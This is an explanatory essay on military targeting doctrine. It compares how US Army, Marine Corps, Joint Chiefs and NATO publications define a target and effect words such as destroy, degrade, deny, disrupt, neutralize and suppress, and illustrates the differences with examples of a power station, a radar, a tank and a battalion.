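# What "destroy" means in military targeting: function, duration, and the problem of telling a machine

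## Targets, functions and effects

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against and what action to take. In the United States and NATO, the vocabulary for this work comes from doctrine, the official written guidance on how forces plan and fight. It includes words for what an attack should bring about, such as destroy, neutralize, suppress, degrade, deny and disrupt. Several of these are everyday words for damage, but in doctrine they also describe how an attack affects the job a target does for its side, and for how long. To destroy a target is, roughly, to damage it so badly that it cannot do that job again until someone rebuilds it.

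### What counts as a target

The American terms come from the September 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, on joint targeting, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the American armed services. "Joint" means that more than one service takes part. *Joint Publication 3-60* defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. A target may be a facility, an individual, a virtual entity, a piece of equipment or an organization.

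A power station that supplies electricity to an enemy headquarters is a possible target because of that function. If the headquarters switches to another supply, the station is physically unchanged, but this reason for attacking it is gone.

The station has many parts, including turbines, transformers, a control room, cabling, offices and a canteen. Planners call such parts target elements, but official sources differ on which parts qualify. The Joint Chiefs refer to the elements that make up the target as a whole, which would include the canteen. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines an element more narrowly, as a feature or object that enables the target's functions, which probably excludes the canteen.

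A critical element is a part of a target on which the target's function depends. NATO requires the part to be essential to the target's primary function, which gives an odd result for a power station with four identical generators. No single generator is essential, yet losing one cuts the station's capacity by a quarter. American analysts assessing a target's vulnerability look for anything whose loss would reduce its ability to function. This looser test is better because a commander may want only a partial loss.

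One level up, the station belongs to a target system, a set of related targets that together produce one output. This system produces electric power and includes other stations, transmission lines and substations. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff put a further layer, the component, between the system and the single target. It groups entities that do a similar job, such as all the generating stations.) The headquarters belongs to a different system, through which the enemy commands its forces, and that system depends on the electrical one. The Joint Chiefs give a similar example, in which an electric power system powers the railways that carry an adversary's military supplies. They write that a target's real importance lies in its relationship to the other targets in its system.

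So nobody can read the station's importance off the station itself. Several of the factors that American analysts weigh have to do with what surrounds a target and what happens after an attack:

- *Cushion* is the amount of disruption a target can absorb while it goes on working, thanks to idle capacity or substitutes.
- *Reserves* are stored resources that tide it over, such as diesel in the headquarters basement.
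- *Depth* is the time between the disruption of a target's activity and a measurable drop in what the system puts out.
- *Recuperation* is the time and cost of getting the function back.

A headquarters has its own generators and enough diesel to run them for three days. If engineers can repair the power station that supplies it within two days, a strike on the station will not leave the headquarters without power, however severe the damage looks in photographs.

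The Joint Chiefs note that people or sensors can generally detect a target's physical characteristics, while its functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern" and have to be reasoned out from known facts. A satellite image can show a hole in the roof of a turbine hall, but analysts must infer whether staff officers down the road still have working radios.

### From objective to assessment

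The joint targeting cycle ties all this to a commander's aims in six phases. The commander first sets objectives and guidance, such as that enemy units must be unable to coordinate while friendly forces cross a river. In target development, analysts work down from whole systems to single targets and their elements, and decide what type and duration of action would create an effect that serves the objective. Here the effect might be that the headquarters has no power during the crossing. Capabilities analysis compares the available means of producing that effect and their likely side effects. The commander then approves a prioritized list of targets and the staff assigns forces to them, and units plan and carry out their missions. The last phase, combat assessment, determines whether the effect occurred. It relies partly on battle damage assessment, which estimates what the attack did to the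 target and its function. If the effect did not occur, the force engages the target again or tries another method. NATO uses the same six phases under slightly different names. In practice the phases overlap, and the Joint Chiefs warn that it may take days, weeks or months to find out whether an effect has occurred.

### What an effect is

The Joint Chiefs define an effect as a change in the physical or behavioural state of a target system, a component, a target or an element. It can result from an action, a set of actions or another effect. Effects are desired if they help achieve an objective and undesired if they hinder it.

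The definition mentions physical and behavioural states but not function, which is odd because function is what makes something a target. The omission is probably harmless. A power station that stops generating has changed its behaviour in any reasonable sense, and elsewhere in the same publication the Joint Chiefs have assessors measure both physical and functional effects, at the level of the element, the target and the system. But someone who had only the definition could treat the fire damage to the turbine hall as the whole effect.

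American planners separate direct effects from indirect ones because one effect can cause another. A direct effect is the immediate consequence of an action, with no other event or mechanism in between. An indirect effect is delayed or displaced, and comes about through intermediate events. At the power station, the wrecked transformer is a direct effect. The headquarters' loss of power is an indirect effect, and so is the confusion at the river when orders go out late and battalions act without them. The commander in the example wanted that confusion, and wrecking the transformer was only a means to it.

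The result of a strike can be hard to judge because the effect that matters most to the commander is often the one furthest from the explosion. The Joint Chiefs concede that indirect effects are harder to recognize and measure, but add that difficulty of assessment should not be the main reason for choosing between direct and indirect effects. They also say that several small effects can combine into more than their sum, and that effects can cascade from one system to another through shared links. Some effects are unintended, since the line that supplies the headquarters may also supply a hospital.

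### The effect comes before the means

A commander orders an effect before the means are chosen. Under the 2018 edition, the commander's concept of operations, an outline of how the operation will run, includes guidance on which effects the commander wants, where, and in which phase. The Joint Chiefs give examples of words this guidance might use: deny, disrupt, delay, suppress, neutralize, destroy, corrupt, usurp, influence. Planners consider weapons and other capabilities in detail only during capabilities analysis, when the Joint Chiefs tell them not to arbitrarily exclude anything that could create the effect. The Joint Chiefs also warn against simply working through a list of targets or basing decisions on which weapons are available.

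In one of their examples, a commander wants to stop enemy flights from an airfield but keep it fit for friendly forces to use once they have captured it. An order to wreck the runway would stop the flights but leave the airfield unfit for those forces. An order that states the effect and its condition leaves planners free to look for a way to meet both aims. Similarly, if the order is that the headquarters must have no power during the crossing, planners might use an air strike on the power station, an intrusion into its control system, or a deal with the people who run it.

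The sequence does not run strictly in one direction, because the available means can change what the commander asks for. If they cannot create the effect, the air, land or maritime component commander concerned can modify the effect, look for different means, or accept that the force will miss the objective in that cycle. Some official wording also does not fit the principle well. NATO's agreed definition of target analysis still refers to the weapons required to obtain "a desired level of damage or casualties" and does not mention function.

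The Joint Chiefs caution that a mission can hit the designated target at the designated time and still not achieve the objective if the stated effect is incomplete or has no clear link to that objective. If the order in the example had been "destroy the power station", the pilots could have done so while the headquarters ran on diesel until the crossing was over.

### The American and NATO definitions

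NATO's agreed definition of a target covers any area, structure, object, person or group of people against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal capability to create specific psychological or physical effects. It explicitly includes people's mindsets, thought processes, attitudes and behaviour, and does not require the target to do anything for the enemy.

The United States defines a target less broadly than NATO does. It has recorded this disagreement in a formal reservation, which NATO prints at the front of the publication, and it reserves the right to follow American doctrine when it takes part in coalition targeting.

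Both definitions cover the power station, so the disagreement matters only for the people of the nearby town. Suppose that they do nothing for the enemy, and that the alliance wants to change their minds about a rumour. They can be a target under NATO's definition, with a radio broadcast as the means, but not under the American one. American forces do broadcast to civilians. The Joint Chiefs describe a 2003 operation in Afghanistan in which radio messages told friendly civilians to avoid activities in an area before a strike there. But the target of that operation was an enemy group, and the messages were meant to keep the civilians out of the way.

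The gap is narrower than the reservation implies. American doctrine accepts effects on minds. Its definition of an effect includes behavioural change, its list of effects includes "influence", and planners following it consider how an individual target reasons and what might sway that person's decisions. The two sides disagree about who or what can be a target. This matters for the effect words because an assessor can try to find out whether a power station has stopped supplying power, but townspeople have no function to check, only a change in what they think or do. A word like "neutralize" is therefore hard to apply to them.

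Germany finds NATO's concept of a target too narrow, while another ally finds it too broad. In its reservation, Germany reads the 2021 edition as limiting targets to the adversary's entities. It holds to the previous edition, under which targets could come from any actor the commander's plan addresses. The most likely explanation for the opposing objections is that the agreed definition and the text around it do not quite match.

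Calling something a "target" does not, under either definition, mean that a force may attack it. NATO states that the term does not imply that an engagement would be lawful, and it requires a legal assessment first. For a power station that also supplies a town, that assessment would have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage.

### Which publications carry the definitions

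The four relevant kinds of publication differ in authority. An American joint publication is authoritative across the services, and commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. If it conflicts with a service's own manual, the joint publication takes precedence unless the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has provided more current and specific guidance.

The Chairman's instructions contain much of the detailed method. One sets standards for developing targets. Another, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), covers the assessments of battle damage, collateral damage and how well the munitions worked. These three assessments may lead to a recommendation to attack again.

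A service manual applies the joint terms to that service's own work. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) uses joint terms "where applicable", which leaves some room for the Army's own terms. It also brings back a codified list of desired effects, which the Army expects will help commanders express their intent.

NATO's publication is guidance for the alliance's commanders and staffs. Member nations agree to use it, subject to any reservations they record. "Target" is an agreed NATO term, but the definitions of "target element" and "critical element" apply only within that publication. American commanders in a coalition follow the NATO doctrine that the United States has ratified. They follow unratified NATO doctrine where it applies and is consistent with American law and doctrine.

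The Joint Chiefs have replaced both the 2018 targeting publication and the 2019 instruction on combat assessment, although NATO's 2021 publication still lists them as related documents. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists joint targeting among the current publications that readers can open online only with a military access card. Outsiders therefore have to work from the 2018 text, along with the Army's manual and NATO's publication, which are both public.

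In the 2018 edition's definition, a target performs a function for "the adversary". The American reservation of 2021 uses the same definition but replaces "the adversary" with "the threat" and "action" with "other action". Both versions require a target to perform a function.

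## What doctrine means by "destroy"

If something is a target because of its function, then "destroy" should describe what happens to that function. Official definitions mostly use the word that way, but they disagree about whether the target has to be physically damaged, how much of its function it has to lose, and whether it has to be beyond repair.

### The definitions

The U.S. Army's targeting manual gives "destroy" three meanings in its table of desired effects. One is to damage the target's condition so that the target "cannot function as intended nor be restored to a usable condition". The other two concern the target's function and are nearly identical. One is permanent damage to all aspects of the function, and the other is permanent impairment of the function's operation, with damage to all its facets. The table has no guidance on when each meaning applies.

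The definitions based on function are less precise than they look. Suppose an attack permanently cuts a radar's range by a tenth in every mode. The damage affects all aspects of the radar's function, but the radar still detects aircraft. The Army probably does not mean to count this radar as destroyed. Its entry for "degrade" describes a function that "still operates, but not fully", and the contrast makes sense only if a destroyed function does not operate at all. Strictly, though, the radar is not degraded either, because that entry covers damage to only some portions of a function.

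The U.S. Army's tactics manual, *FM 3-90* (2023), treats "destroy" as a task that a commander gives a unit, and defines it separately for forces and equipment. To destroy an enemy force is to make it physically "combat-ineffective until it is reconstituted", or rebuilt as a fighting unit. To destroy a combat system, such as a tank, is to damage it so badly that it cannot perform "any function" and making it usable again would require entirely rebuilding it.

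The U.S. Army's dictionary, *Operational Terms*, repeats the definition of "destroy" for forces but leaves out the one for combat systems, so its entry doesn't cover a single tank. The next entry, "destruction", applies only to the calculated effects of artillery fire. It means putting a target out of action permanently, or making it ineffective for a long time, by causing 30 per cent casualties or materiel damage.

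NATO's agreed definition appears in *AJP-10.1*, its doctrine on information operations, which Britain publishes with some national additions. To destroy a target is to damage it so badly that it is "unable to fulfil its intended function without being reconstituted or entirely ...". For information operations staff, NATO adds that this refers to "physically damaging" an enemy system or entity. The rest of NATO's addition is garbled. Read literally, it says the damage must leave the target unable to "reduce adversary command and control capability", when reducing that capability is presumably the purpose of the attack.

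The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) defines "destroy" as ruining the "structure, organic existence, or condition" of enemy forces, combat systems, funding sources or civic infrastructure. The damage must be so severe that the target cannot perform its "primary function" and cannot be made usable without being entirely rebuilt.

| Definition | Physical damage? | How much function must go? | Can anyone restore it? |
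|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army targeting manual, wording about condition | Probably | The target cannot function as intended | No |
| U.S. Army targeting manual, wordings about function | Not required | All aspects or facets suffer | No, the damage is permanent |
| U.S. Army tactics manual, forces | Yes | The force is combat-ineffective | Yes, by reconstitution |
| U.S. Army tactics manual, combat systems | Damage, of no stated kind | Any function at all | Only by entire rebuilding |
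| U.S. Army dictionary, "destruction" by artillery | Casualties or materiel damage of 30 per cent | The target is out of action or ineffective | Possibly, after a long time |
| NATO, agreed definition | Damage, of no stated kind | The intended function | By reconstitution or entire rebuilding |
| NATO, addition for information operations | Yes | The target's function | Not mentioned |
| U.S. Marine Corps | Probably, though funding sources are an awkward fit | The primary function | Only by entire rebuilding |

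The differences in the last column are smaller than they seem. With enough money and time, a state can rebuild almost anything, so a definition that rules out restoration altogether would hardly ever apply. How long damage must last to count as permanent is a separate problem.

### The argument from function

The definitions rest on an argument that doctrine never sets out in one place. It runs like this:

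1. A force attacks a target because of the function the target performs.
2. The effect the commander orders is a change in that function.
3. A target can suffer damage and keep its function.
4. A target can lose its function without suffering damage.
5. So damage alone does not settle whether a target is destroyed.

The opening premise comes almost directly from the American definition of a target. It also shows in how the U.S. Army sorts targets by their function on the battlefield rather than by their equipment. Radars, for example, fall into three of its categories. Radars that locate enemy guns belong with fire support, radar sites that watch for aircraft with air defence, and ground surveillance radars with reconnaissance.

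The U.S. Marine Corps is the clearest authority on what the commander orders. It describes the end state of targeting as the desired effect on the function that a target performs for the enemy. That function can be a future one, which explains an apparent exception in the U.S. Army's tactics manual, where encircled troops are expected to destroy or incapacitate most of their own equipment before they slip away. The equipment does nothing for the enemy at that point, but the obvious reason to wreck it is that the enemy might otherwise use it. The Marine definition covers this case by including things that "could be used to the advantage of an adversary".

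A target can be damaged and still work. A fire in a power station's canteen, for example, damages the station without reducing its power output.

A target can lose its function without being damaged. The U.S. Marine Corps describes three places where a force could interrupt an enemy's satellite communications: the satellite, the radio links to and from it, and the ground station that controls it. Jamming the links stops the traffic but leaves the satellite and the ground station undamaged. U.S. Army and NATO assessors judge damage and function separately after an attack, which would serve little purpose if physical damage always showed how much function the target had lost.

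The conclusion follows, but it is modest, and the premise that a target can lose function without damage supports it less than one might think. The premise does not show that an attack without damage can *destroy* a target. A jammed satellite carries traffic again when the jamming ends, and no official definition would count it as destroyed in the meantime. An attack without physical damage destroys a target only if the loss of function lasts and the definition of "destroy" does not require physical damage.

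One objection is that "destroy" may simply describe what has happened to an object, as it does in ordinary English, and that loss of function is only a convenient sign that it has happened. Several of the definitions refer to the object as well as its function. They mention its "condition" or its "structure", or require an attack to make a force ineffective "physically".

Doctrinal definitions of "destroy" that mention damage or ruin almost always specify how severe it must be, measured by what the target can no longer do. The target must be unable to function as intended, or to perform its primary function. A burnt-out canteen does not meet that test, however thoroughly it burns, if the target can still function. Only the artillery definition gives an amount of damage, 30 per cent, and it applies only to calculated effects. That damage is still supposed to put the target out of action.

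The objection shows that some official texts require physical damage as well as loss of function, but not that damage alone is enough.

### Two readings

The claim that "destroy" means more than physical damage can be understood in two ways. On the *physical reading*, the attack must physically damage the target, and that damage must take away the target's function. On the *functional reading*, the target must lose its function completely and lastingly, whether or not it is physically damaged.

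The tactics manual's definition for forces and NATO's addition for information operations both support the physical reading, since both use the word "physically". The Marine definition also suggests it, because "ruin" and "structure" are words for material things. But that definition includes funding sources, and it is hard to see what the structure of a funding source would be or how anyone could physically ruin it.

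The U.S. Army's targeting manual gives the functional reading its best support. Two of its three meanings of "destroy" refer to damage to a *function*, which is not a material thing that a bomb can hit. The same table defines "damage" as reducing the "soundness, effectiveness, or perfection" of something. By that definition, making a radar less effective damages it, even if this leaves no mark. Even the wording about the target's condition might then cover non-physical damage, although "restored to a usable condition" sounds more like repairing an object.

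The Army's dictionary contains weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reproduces the joint definition of a cyberspace attack, which lists destruction among the effects an attack can create in cyberspace. This suggests an attacker can destroy something by erasing data, but the joint definition of cyberspace includes computers and other hardware as well as data, so the destruction could be physical, such as a ruined processor.

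NATO's agreed definition fits either reading because it does not specify the kind of damage. The addition of "physically" does little to show which reading is right. NATO may have added it to spell out what the agreed definition already meant, or because the information staff needed a narrower definition.

The functional reading suits the targeting manuals better, because American and NATO doctrine both allow a target to be a virtual entity, such as an online account, which has no material parts of its own. If destruction required physical damage, an attacker could destroy the machines an account runs on but not the account itself. The physical reading suits the tactics manual, whose definitions are for troops and their equipment. Anyone who says a target is "destroyed" therefore needs to say whose definition they are using, as the three cases below show.

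### A tank, a radar and a battalion

**A tank has a wrecked gun but working tracks.** The tank is physically damaged, so both readings give the same answer, which depends on how much function the tank has lost and whether anyone can restore it. If a workshop can fit a new gun, the tank is not destroyed under any of the definitions for targets or equipment, because replacing a gun is a repair, well short of entirely rebuilding the tank.

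The definitions give different answers if the damage is worse. Suppose the hit warps the turret and hull so badly that the tank can still drive but cannot fire again unless a factory rebuilds it from scratch. Under the Marine definition it counts as destroyed, assuming that a tank's primary function is to fight with its gun. Under the tactics manual it does not, because it can still carry people and tow other vehicles and so has not lost the ability to perform "any function". Under the targeting manual the answer is unclear. The tank cannot function as intended, but whether a tank that only drives is in "a usable condition" depends on what someone wants to use it for.

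NATO's phrase "intended function" doesn't specify whose intention counts. A tank's designers intended it to fire its gun. But if the enemy commander is using it as a mobile command post, a strike that disables the gun and leaves the radios working has not affected the function that made the tank worth attacking. Doctrine's own reasoning favours the enemy's intention over the designers', since an object qualifies as a target because of what it does for its side. The Marine phrase "primary function" has the same weakness, because the main function a vehicle was designed for may not be its primary function when it is attacked.

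On the physical reading of "destroy", an attack that leaves a radar undamaged has not destroyed it, even if the crew has fled.

On the functional reading, the radar site usually isn't destroyed either, even though the radar has stopped detecting aircraft. If the original crew can come back in the morning, or another crew can take over, the function has lapsed for a night, which fits neither "permanent" nor "entirely rebuilt". The answer changes only if nobody else can operate the radar and nobody can learn to, which would be unusual. In that case, its side has lost the use of the radar for good although the set is in perfect order, so the site is at least arguably destroyed on the functional reading but not on the physical one.

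It also matters whether the target was the radar set or the whole radar unit, including its crew. The crew's flight did nothing to the set, but it meant that part of the unit escaped. The tactics manual treats driving a force off as different from destroying it, since it lists destroying enemy forces, capturing them and forcing them to withdraw as separate ways to clear an area.

A more likely case of destruction without physical damage is a radar whose software an attacker has erased, when no copy exists and nobody can rewrite it. The hardware is intact, but the radar will never detect another aircraft. It is destroyed under the functional reading but not under the physical one, unless a change to the contents of a memory chip counts as physical damage, in which case the two readings are nearly the same.

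Suppose a battalion of 600 soldiers has lost 300. For artillery purposes, it counted as "destroyed" at its 180th casualty, or 30 percent of its strength. It is not yet clear whether it is destroyed in the tactical sense, because the U.S. Army says that the damage needed to make a unit combat-ineffective depends on the unit's type, discipline and morale. One battalion might still hold a bridge with 300 soldiers, while another might fall apart after losing 100.

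The same battalion can therefore count as destroyed under one dictionary entry but not under the entry next to it. The conflict is less serious than it looks, because the artillery entry is a standard for calculations. Planners need a figure to work with before an attack, and they use 30 per cent. It would be a mistake to use that figure afterwards to declare a unit destroyed when it is still returning fire.

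How the battalion lost its soldiers also matters. If the missing 300 are dead or wounded, the physical condition is met and only the battalion's effectiveness is in question. If they deserted after hearing a radio broadcast, the battalion may be just as ineffective and need just as much rebuilding, so it could count as destroyed on the functional reading. It probably could not on the tactics manual's wording, because the broadcast did not "physically" do anything to it. If the soldiers' physical absence were enough, a battalion on leave would also meet the physical condition.

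Requiring destruction to be permanent works worst for military units. The U.S. Army's *The fallacy and myth of reconstitution* gives the German 6th Army as an example of an army that had to rebuild. It was destroyed at Stalingrad, reconstituted, and nearly destroyed again before the war ended. The tactics manual's definition fits this history because it treats a unit as destroyed until it is reconstituted. The targeting manual's wording about condition requires that the target cannot be restored to a usable condition. Under that wording, either the 6th Army was not destroyed at Stalingrad, which is absurd, or the later army was a new one with the old name. The second reading is defensible, but an assessor should not have to decide whether two armies are the same before reporting the result of a battle. The tactics manual's definition is therefore better for units.

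### Unable, or only idle

Several of the definitions depend on the word "cannot" or "unable", which describes what a target is able to do. A target that is doing nothing but is still able to do its job is therefore not destroyed.

Radars, for example, give away their position when they transmit, so a crew that expects an attack may switch its radar off and wait. Because a radar that goes quiet after a strike may be either wrecked or working but switched off, silence alone is poor evidence of destruction.

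NATO, the Marine Corps and the Army's tactics manual all say that a destroyed target cannot function unless someone reconstitutes it or entirely rebuilds it. A radar that has no electricity, has no crew or is switched off also cannot function, in one sense, but it is not destroyed, because reconnecting a cable, finding another crew or pressing a switch is not rebuilding. The radar still has the ability that a destroyed one has lost, even if it will be some time before anyone uses it.

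The U.S. Army distinguishes a target's capability from its intent in describing what a commander should learn from a battle damage assessment. The assessment covers the target's capabilities, "whether full or partial", and its likely reactions or any change in its intent. A crew that has decided to stay off the air, for example, has changed its intent without losing any capability.

Doctrine uses "defeat," not "destroy," to cover loss of will. The U.S. Marine Corps considers an enemy defeated if it loses either the physical means or the will to fight. By that definition, an army that surrenders with every tank in running order is defeated, even though none of its tanks has been destroyed.

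The opposite mistake is to assume that a target still works because it is active. A radar whose receiver has burnt out can't detect anything, but its antenna can keep turning. From a distance, it would look in better condition than an undamaged radar that its crew had switched off.

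## Neutralize, suppress, degrade, deny and disrupt

A destroyed radar has lost its function completely and, for practical purposes, permanently. Many attacks remove only part of a target's function, or remove all of it for an hour or a week. Commanders use other words to order these smaller effects, and those words cause more confusion than "destroy" does because official texts use the same word for different effects.

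### A grid of four effects

In its 2023 targeting manual, the U.S. Army defines destroy, degrade, deny and disrupt in almost identical sentences. The definitions differ only in whether the damage to the function is permanent or temporary, and whether it affects all of the function or only part of it. They fill a two-by-two grid, although the manual doesn't draw one and lists the four words separately among two dozen terms.

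One example of a target is an air defence radar that detects aircraft in every direction out to 200 kilometres and reports their bearing, distance and height to a missile battery.

| | All of the function | Part of the function |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Destroy: the radar never detects another aircraft. | Degrade: the radar can never measure height again, but it still reports bearing and distance. |
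| Temporary | Deny: the radar loses power and detects nothing until morning. | Disrupt: jamming blinds the radar to the north for two hours, but it still sees in other directions. |

The grid works well for cases as clear as these. But "deny" has the same weakness as "destroy", because "all" describes how widely a function is harmed but not how severely. Read literally, the definition counts a radar as denied to the enemy if it loses a tenth of its range in every direction for an hour. Here too, the Army presumably means that no function is left.

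The Army also uses "deny" in an older, looser sense, meaning to hinder the enemy's use of space, personnel or facilities. This can include destroying them. An order to deny the enemy a radar site could therefore mean shutting it down for one night or destroying it.

### Why neutralize and suppress do not fit

The Army's main definition of "neutralize" is to make a weapon system or manoeuvre unit ineffective or unusable "for a specific period of time". This covers only the target's condition during that period. If the order is to neutralize a radar from two until six in the morning, a bomb that wrecks it for good also satisfies the order, unless the commander wanted the radar back afterwards. So although "neutralize" resembles "deny" with a set period, it doesn't fit in a single cell of the grid, where a loss is either temporary or permanent.

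The U.S. Army's *Targeting* (2015), which the 2023 manual replaced, defined "neutralize" even more broadly, as making enemy personnel or materiel incapable of interfering with a particular operation. If the radar can still follow airliners but can no longer guide missiles towards the aircraft on the raid, it is neutralized for that raid, even though most of its function survives. Depending on the case, a neutralized target could belong in any of the four cells.

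To "suppress" a weapon system is to lower its performance temporarily below the level it needs for its mission. Under the Army's fuller definition, this happens at a specific time and for a specified duration. Suppose the missile battery needs to detect aircraft at 100 kilometres to have time to fire. Jamming that cuts the radar's range from 200 kilometres to 120 disrupts the radar but does not suppress it. Cutting the range to 80 does both. The two results belong in the same cell, and only the battery's need for warning distinguishes them. If the battery faced slower aircraft and needed only 50 kilometres, cutting the radar's range to 80 would not suppress it.

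The Army describes suppression as "temporary or transient degradation", but the definitions of "degrade" in the same table require permanent damage. Taken literally, these definitions would make suppression impossible, because the damage would have to be both temporary and permanent.

The fuller definition also covers "suspected" weapon systems, so a force can try to suppress a radar that is not there. An assessor could then show that nothing had interfered with the mission, but not that the radar had lost performance.

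"Suppress" has a wider meaning for air defences, where it can include destruction. Joint doctrine uses "suppression of enemy air defenses" for activities that neutralize, destroy or temporarily degrade those defences, according to C4ISRNET's *Joint Staff links cyber ops to countering air missile threats* (2017).

The remedy is to give the details of the effect along with the term for it. The U.S. Army wants whoever assesses an effect to know when it is required and for how long, and it tells staffs to set quantifiable criteria, such as how long to suppress or disrupt a target. Yet the effects column in the manual's sample attack guidance table contains only the words "Neutralize" and "Destroy". The sample is presumably simplified, but staffs may well use it as a model.

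### Changes within the Army

An officer's idea of "degrade" may depend on when they trained. The U.S. Army's *The Targeting Process* (2010) defined it as using "nonlethal or temporary means" to make the enemy's command systems and information collection less effective. The 2015 manual dropped the restriction on means, and the 2023 manual defined the damage as permanent. The 2023 list also includes "diminish", which the Army describes as similar to "degrade" but "without the kinetic overtones". "Kinetic" here refers to physical force, such as explosives.

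The meaning of "deny" has also changed. In 2010 its leading definition was to withhold information about the Army's own capabilities and intentions, which has nothing to do with damaging a target. The 2010 and 2015 manuals both listed destroying enemy equipment as a way to deny the enemy the use of radio and radar frequencies, and both noted that the denial would last only until the enemy could rebuild. They therefore treated denial as the aim and destruction as one way to achieve it, whereas the two are alternatives on the grid.

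The 2015 definition of "disrupt" was written with troops in mind. To disrupt an enemy meant to upset its formation or tempo, interrupt its timetable, or cause its forces to attack too early or piecemeal. A radar has no formation to upset, and the definition includes no measure of how much function a target loses.

Grant, in *Detect, Deny, Degrade, Disrupt, Destroy, Deceive* (2023), compared three joint publications, on information operations, cyberspace and hostile networks such as terrorist groups. All three define destroy, degrade, deny and disrupt, but they define them differently. Grant attributes this to the publications' different targets, which are people's minds, computers and data, and organizations. This explains some of the variety, since "disrupt" can reasonably mean one thing for a column of troops and another for a data link. But it cannot explain why the Army's grid and joint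 cyberspace doctrine disagree, because both define the words by what happens to a function.

Grant also checked the November 2021 edition of the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms. It lists 32 words for strategic effects but defines only one, "neutralize". For the rest, it states that the ordinary dictionary meaning often applies. Grant therefore turned to the Collins English dictionary and, to get a manageable list, treated "suppress" as a synonym of "deny" and "neutralize" as a synonym of "disrupt". Grant acknowledges that these choices are subjective. They also drop the time period from "neutralize" and the threshold from "suppress", which are the most useful parts of the military definitions.

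### The cyberspace definitions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12* (2018), on cyberspace operations, makes "deny" the general term. To deny a target function is to prevent access to it, its operation or its availability, by a specified level and for a specified time. There are three ways to do this:

- To *degrade* a target is to deny some percentage of its capacity. The order states the percentage, and may also state a time.
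- To *disrupt* a target is to deny it completely but temporarily, normally with a start and a stop time.
- To *destroy* a target is to deny it completely and irreparably.

The phrase "a percentage of capacity" could mean the share the target loses or the share it keeps. The Joint Chiefs call disruption a special case of degradation at 100 per cent, so the percentage must be the share lost.

Suppose that the radar relies on a networked computer, so that an Army staff and a cyber unit might both plan an attack on it. They would describe the results like this:

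| Result | Army targeting manual | Joint cyberspace doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| The radar never works again. | Destroy | Destroy |
| The radar permanently loses part of its function. | Degrade | Degrade |
| The radar stops working for two hours. | Deny | Disrupt |
| The radar loses part of its function for two hours. | Disrupt | Degrade, with a stated time |

They agree about permanent effects and disagree about temporary ones. In the cyber unit's vocabulary, all four results are also forms of denial.

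The disagreement could cause harm. If a cyber unit reports that it will "disrupt" the radar from two until four, it means the radar will detect nothing during that time. An Army planner who follows the grid would expect the radar to keep some of its function, and might send aircraft on a needlessly long route. The opposite mistake is worse, because it could expose aircraft to the radar. If a cyber unit asks the Army to "disrupt" the radar, the Army might blind it in only one direction while aircraft arrive from another. An order to "deny" the radar is less dangerous in practice, because the cyberspace definition requires a level and a time, and a careful unit would ask for them.

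The Joint Chiefs issued a revised edition of the cyberspace publication in December 2022. It is unclassified but open only to people with a Defense Department access card, as DefenseScoop reported in *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). The conflict between definitions has very probably survived the revision, since *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (Hillebrand and Ault, 2023), a teaching text for the U.S. Army War College, cites the 2022 edition and gives the same definitions of deny, degrade, disrupt and destroy. The primer's definition of "disrupt" therefore differs from the one in the Army's targeting manual, published the same year.

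### The "four D's"

The cyberspace definitions closely follow the wording of *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009) and very likely derive from it. The U.S. Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which then had overall responsibility for the American military's information operations, wrote the lexicon to give planners, testers and operators of cyber weapons a shared vocabulary. One chapter covers the "four D's": deny, destroy, degrade and disrupt. People in information operations had used these words for years without a formal definition that applied across the Defense Department.

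The compilers reviewed earlier attempts to define these terms and disliked all of them. One proposal defined degradation as permanent, whether partial or total, and disruption as temporary and of unspecified extent. They objected that "degrade" in common use does not imply a duration and rarely means a total loss. They also complained that the two definitions overlapped, which is hard to follow, since one covered permanent effects and the other temporary ones. Another proposal limited "deny" to withholding information about friendly forces, a meaning the Army's manual still carried a year later.

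The compilers criticized a 2002 planning guide from the Joint Forces Staff College for fitting the four D's into the corners of a "quad chart", with time along one axis and amount along the other. They argued that this forced unnatural meanings on "degrade" and "disrupt", and that the confusion could lead to errors in operations. The Army's 2023 definitions produce a chart with the same two axes and are open to the same criticism, since few English speakers would guess that a "degraded" radar is one that nobody can repair.

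In place of the chart, the compilers proposed three variables. *Scope* is which functions or people the effect covers, *level* is how much of the function is lost, and *time* is when the effect starts and how long it lasts. They wrote denial as a function of all three:

D = D(s, l, t)

Denial becomes destruction as its level approaches 100 per cent and its duration approaches infinity. Even the destruction of a bridge is described as only "effectively permanent", because an enemy with enough time and resources can rebuild it.

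Separating scope from level solves the problem of the radar that loses a tenth of its range in every direction. The scope of the loss is the whole function, and its level is 10 per cent. The Army's grid has only one axis for both, so it provides no way to distinguish this radar from one that can no longer detect anything.

The compilers' main illustration is an order to deny an enemy the use of a bridge. A force could block the bridge with disabled vehicles for a time, weaken it so that it carries only light vehicles and people on foot, or destroy it. It could also combine effects, by stopping all traffic for three hours and then limiting it to vehicles under two tons. The grid has no cell for that combination, but anyone can describe it by giving a level and a time for each stage. A sign claiming that the bridge is mined might achieve the same objective without reducing what the bridge can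 carry, and the compilers class this as manipulation.

One of their sample orders in the new style is to degrade the traffic on all channels of a communications tower by 75 per cent for three hours, starting at 0630. Anyone can check afterwards whether that happened. On the Army's grid, though, this does not count as degradation, because the effect lasts only three hours.

The three variables can also express "suppress", but only if the planner knows the task involved. For the battery that needs 100 kilometres of warning, suppressing the radar means cutting its 200-kilometre range by more than half, a figure that comes from the battery's task.

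### Thirty per cent and ten per cent

The U.S. Army's 2015 manual lists "neutralization", a computed effect of artillery fire, separately from the verb "neutralize". Neutralization makes a target ineffective for a short period by causing 10 per cent casualties or materiel damage. The corresponding figure for "destruction" is 30 per cent, and the manual gives none for suppression.

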